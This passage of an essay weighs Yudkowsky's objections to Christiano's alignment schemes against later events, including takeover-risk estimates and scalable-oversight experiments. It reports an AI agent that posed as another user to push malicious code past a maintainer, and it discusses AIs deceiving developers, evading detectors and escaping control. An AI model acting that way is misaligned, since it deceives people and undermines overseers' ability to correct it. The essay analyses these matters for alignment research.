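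But these reasons don't obviously justify going from 40% to zero. If hidden problems ruin half of all plans, however good they look, a plan that seems certain to work falls to 50% and one that seems 40% likely falls to 20%. The rule makes more sense in terms of odds, but its severity then depends heavily on what probability "certain" stands for, which Yudkowsky didn't say. If it means 99%, a fall to 50% divides the odds by 99, and the same division takes a 40% plan to about 0.7%, which he might well round to zero. If it means 90%, the odds are divided by only 9, and the 40% plan still has a chance of about 7%.

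The rule applies to MIRI's plans as much as to Christiano's, and Yudkowsky applied it to both. It doesn't apply in the same way to the laboratories trying to build AGI, although that task is also complicated and untested. They can fail repeatedly and try again, and only one of them has to succeed. If 20 independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

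Alignment researchers would have some of the same advantage if they could revise their methods before AI becomes dangerous, as Christiano hoped. The discount rule is therefore a better reason to distrust a finished plan than to dismiss a research programme. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarised Yudkowsky's premise as the claim that nobody has a plausible strategy or is on track to find one. The rule supports only the claim that nobody has a plausible strategy.

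### Praise for the same work

Yudkowsky admired Christiano's work throughout. In the 2018 essay, he called the idea of exact imitation a "genuinely different viewpoint" and said it was why he remained excited about Christiano's thinking. He recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use". He considered it a rare achievement to address any alignment difficulty directly, even with an idea that created other difficulties. He also said that no MIRI paper could align an AGI either.

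Yudkowsky nevertheless concluded from the objections that amplification couldn't produce an aligned AGI unless its makers already had an aligned superintelligence. He distinguished this from merely needing further insights, but then softened the claim by adding "who knows what further insights may really bring?" and saying that the scheme didn't work "in the present state". Christiano agreed with that last statement.

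In 2021, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's foundational ideas were "all wrong", but that ten more like him might help. He said this in an answer about the whole field, and described most of the rest as a "vast desert" of work that seemed fake, pointless or predictable. By then he doubted that more money for the field would help. He had also been unpleasantly surprised by how little new design AI needed to become more general and how fast it improved with more computing power. His technical objections to amplification had changed little since 2018, so his greater pessimism about the field probably came more from the speed of AI progress.

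### What "AGI Ruin" added

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe. He wrote in the preamble that he wasn't calling anything impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work reliably. He expected early methods to be elaborate and fragile, and good ones to be simple, which helps explain why he used "complicated" as a criticism.

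He gave two reasons why researchers wouldn't find those ideas in time. They have to succeed on the first try with an AI capable of killing everyone, and they have to do it before less careful groups catch up. He estimated that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He wrote that the first constraint would be frightening even with unlimited time, and the second even with unlimited safe retries.

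The time limit also raises the standard that an alignment method has to meet. A safe but weak AI doesn't stop anybody else from building a dangerous one, so Yudkowsky argued that the first group has to align an AI powerful enough to prevent this. His standard was otherwise low, since he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky also explained why he expected so little from early experiments. At some level of ability, an AI can behave well in order to deceive its developers. He assumed for the sake of argument that this problem would appear about midway through the alignment problems of a superintelligence, so around half of them would first appear after it. Nobody had measured the actual share. Researchers might deliberately create some of the later problems in weaker systems, as Christiano hoped, but they would have to predict the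 right ones and find solutions that still worked in much stronger AIs.

Several items on the list also apply to ELK. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to train an AI to care about things in the world instead of its sensor readings and rewards, and that no webcam picture guarantees that the world outside it is safe. ARC's story of the diamond and the camera illustrates the same problem. He also thought that an AI's concepts would be utterly alien, and ARC expected honest translation to be hardest in that case.

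Yudkowsky objected to interpretability because discovering a system's plan to kill everyone doesn't tell anybody how to build a system without such a plan. This objection is less damaging to ELK, because an honest reporter would let people reject dangerous plans and choose among the rest. But he also warned that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Searching many plans for one that passes the reporter's check could similarly turn up a dangerous plan that passes. ELK would withstand that objection only if the reporter remained honest about plans that a much more capable system had selected to pass the check.

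## How the sentence was quoted and what has happened since

On 1 May 2022, a month after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, a short LessWrong post opened with his sentence about Christiano and used it to criticize ELK. Its author called ELK a "philosophical rabbit hole of caveats" and compared it to yak shaving, slang for doing an endless series of small chores before the real task.

The author mainly objected that asking an AI whether it is lying achieves nothing, because anyone who could trust the answer could already trust the AI. ARC meant to rely on its reporter instead of the AI's word, but people would need a reason to trust the reporter too, so the objection restates the problem ARC was trying to solve. The author also argued that a sufficiently smart AI can get around any clever constraint, which would count equally against every other alignment method.

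A commenter replied that ELK was less elaborate than it looked. ARC used its causal diagrams only to make the idea concrete, and filled much of the report with simple strategies and the reasons they fail. If the commenter was right, "incredibly complicated" describes ARC's report better than the idea behind it. The phrase still fits amplification, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

Few people seem to have quoted the sentence directly, but others reached similar verdicts. Under the April essay, one commenter wrote that the "unworkable" strategy in the ELK report had shown them that nobody knew what to do. When asked what was unworkable, the commenter said that ELK itself looked important, but that ARC's plan to use a solution to ELK for recursive delegation made little sense.

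A 2023 essay on the state of alignment research was harsher about Christiano's newer work, which it called an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". Its author argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and simple tricks, and expected the same of alignment, yet put the risk of an AI catastrophe within 20 years at only about 5%. The closest the essay came to a plausible plan was having AIs help people supervise smarter AIs, which is close to Christiano's older idea of iterated amplification. A person can therefore share Yudkowsky's low opinion of Christiano's theoretical work without sharing his pessimism.

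### Takeoff and the Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. Christiano expected it to be gradual. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so people would see AI transforming the economy before the fastest changes began. Yudkowsky thought AI might become overwhelmingly powerful with much less warning. A gradual takeoff would give researchers more time to test alignment methods on systems that are capable but not yet lethal.

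The two men looked for a prediction they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

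Yudkowsky won, but the result is modest evidence. At those limits, it was twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's, which makes it one bit of evidence. If no AI had reached gold, that would have favored Christiano's view by only about an eighth of a bit, because both men thought that outcome likely. The bet also tested only the speed of progress in mathematics. An AI can improve quickly at mathematics while the economy changes gradually, and neither fact settles whether amplification works.

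A reader who went through *AGI Ruin* point by point in 2026 concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's over the previous four years. The reader credited Christiano with foreseeing that developers would train AIs on many short tasks, and that AIs would speed up research alongside people before they could do it alone. The sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky had warned about had not happened. Current AI agents also generally accepted new instructions mid-task without resisting. The reader's main complaint was that Yudkowsky warns about "sufficiently powerful" AI without specifying how powerful that is, which makes it hard to use any existing system as evidence against his warnings.

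One commenter replied that danger may not rise steadily with ability. Suppose an AI can't deceive its overseers until its ability reaches 100 on some scale, and each new model adds 5 points. The models at 85, 90 and 95 seem safe, but the model at 100 escapes control after a step no bigger than the others. Steady progress is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Another commenter reported a recent conversation in which Christiano had put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40%.

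An incident in July 2026 also weakens the case from well-behaved agents. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's account of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's human maintainer blocked the code, the agent posed as another user to argue for accepting it. The testers had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the test is poor evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The maintainer was also not one of the agent's operators, so the agent was not strictly resisting correction. But it did deceive a person to complete its task, and an AI that deceives outsiders might also deceive its operators.

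### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by telling the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AIs would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible.

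In a podcast interview, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (Patel, 2026), he estimated that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, unless development slows.

These figures are much more alarming than his guesses in June 2022, when he put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 15% and the overall risk of losing control to AI at around 20%. A superintelligence isn't quite the same thing as a singularity, and the new figures assume that nobody slows down. Even so, he now thinks a similar event is more than twice as likely, with a deadline at least two years earlier. He has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view of how little time may be left.

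Christiano has moved less on whether the situation is hopeless. His figures for full-speed development imply that a superintelligence built in that year would have well over a 30% chance of taking over before the year ends, assuming a takeover within the year requires a superintelligence. That is a terrible risk, but Yudkowsky would put it far higher. Christiano also said a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone.

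*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that better security would take at least several months and perhaps a year. His reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's argument about time, since a rival can eliminate a careful laboratory's lead overnight by stealing its methods. Christiano acknowledged that few people share his view, and he was speaking for himself, not for the board.

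DeepMind is no longer the obvious candidate for the project closest to building a lethal AI. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. This makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument, because he expected other laboratories to take DeepMind's place if it held back.

The world's survival until December 2026 doesn't refute him either, because he gave no date. It is slight evidence against anyone who expected a quick end. Survival should count by about a third of a bit against a view that implied a 20% chance of extinction by now, for example. Yudkowsky has sometimes set a deadline. In September 2022 he asked on a prediction market whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar in AI and cognitive science in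 2006. According to one commenter, he bet the probability down to 25%. That question is about interpretability, though, and he set no such test for Christiano's schemes.

### What became of the schemes

ARC has moved on from the version of ELK in its 2021 report. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, explains that the group now wants to estimate how often an AI would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. If an AI did so on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs would miss the problem 99.9% of the time. ARC hopes to calculate the frequency from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

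ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher's example is estimating how many of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors and how many have an odd number. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000, 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. An ordinary sampling estimate would assume the same four-point lead for "even" across the whole billion. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two groups should be about equal, and treats each number as giving no information about the others. It therefore counts only the surplus of 40 already found, which is almost nothing out of a billion.

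The mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong if the numbers do follow a hidden pattern. ARC answers that any such pattern has an explanation, and that somebody could give it to the estimator as advice. The approach appeals to ARC because a deceptive AI might behave well on every input its developers try.

ARC already has an algorithm that does this for a simple type of network with random weights. It works out how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next, and on average needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. But trained networks contain structure that random ones lack. ARC wants to record that structure as training creates it, because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn how it works. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial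 example of this step.

The part of the programme closest to ELK is an attempt to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, as the tampered footage in the SmartVault does. ARC has mostly set this part aside, and nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The researcher also expects ARC to need years before it can test ways of using its tools to choose what an AI should be aligned to. Yudkowsky's claim about time therefore looks strong as applied to ARC. If Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is about right, his institute's method could easily come too late, even if its mathematics is sound.

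Christiano's older ideas have had more influence on the companies building AI. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Rohin Shah as lead author. The paper makes "amplified oversight" one of its main defences against misaligned AI. The term covers methods, including debate, in which AIs help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. These methods descend from Christiano's schemes, and Yudkowsky had expected DeepMind to destroy the world before those schemes were ready. Their place in DeepMind's safety plan counts against the idea that such schemes are too complicated for a real laboratory to use, but it doesn't show whether they will control a superhuman AI.

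Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well such oversight works in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side supervises or tries to catch the other. They scored the models with Elo ratings, as used in chess, and fitted curves relating general ability to performance in each game. They then used the curves to calculate what happens when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Amplification has a similar chain, though its overseers also include a person.

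For a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the calculated chance of success was about 52% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10% when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a simulated war game. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91% against the weaker player. The chances of success fell further for stronger systems. These percentages were extrapolated from small games, so they probably don't carry over exactly to a real superintelligence. Debate had the most encouraging result, but a method that fails almost half the time would not be acceptable if one failure could kill everyone.

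### Whether AI can help

According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. A 40% chance would fit this description. Yudkowsky discounts for optimism and treats 40% as zero, so he could read the same assessment as an admission of defeat.

Christiano predicted in 2022 that AIs would help with alignment research, and there is now some evidence that they can do so usefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas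 from 28 experienced researchers.

But the agents could measure whether each method worked. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to research judgement in *TASTE*, where AIs had to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone guessing at random would score at least 60% about once in 25 attempts, so even the best model showed little sign of judgement. In a rerun in November 2026, newer models did no better than chance.

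One commenter on the 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin* argued that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated research into making AI more capable. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so an AI can try many more ideas for the same money. Another commenter replied that this safety research had not addressed the kind of problems people must solve to align a superintelligence, and that AI companies had much better ways of training AIs to write software than to do conceptual research.

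People did considerably better than the models in *TASTE*, so the results don't refute Christiano's view that people can tell good alignment research from bad. But if only people can choose between proposals, their judgement will limit how much AI can speed up the work.
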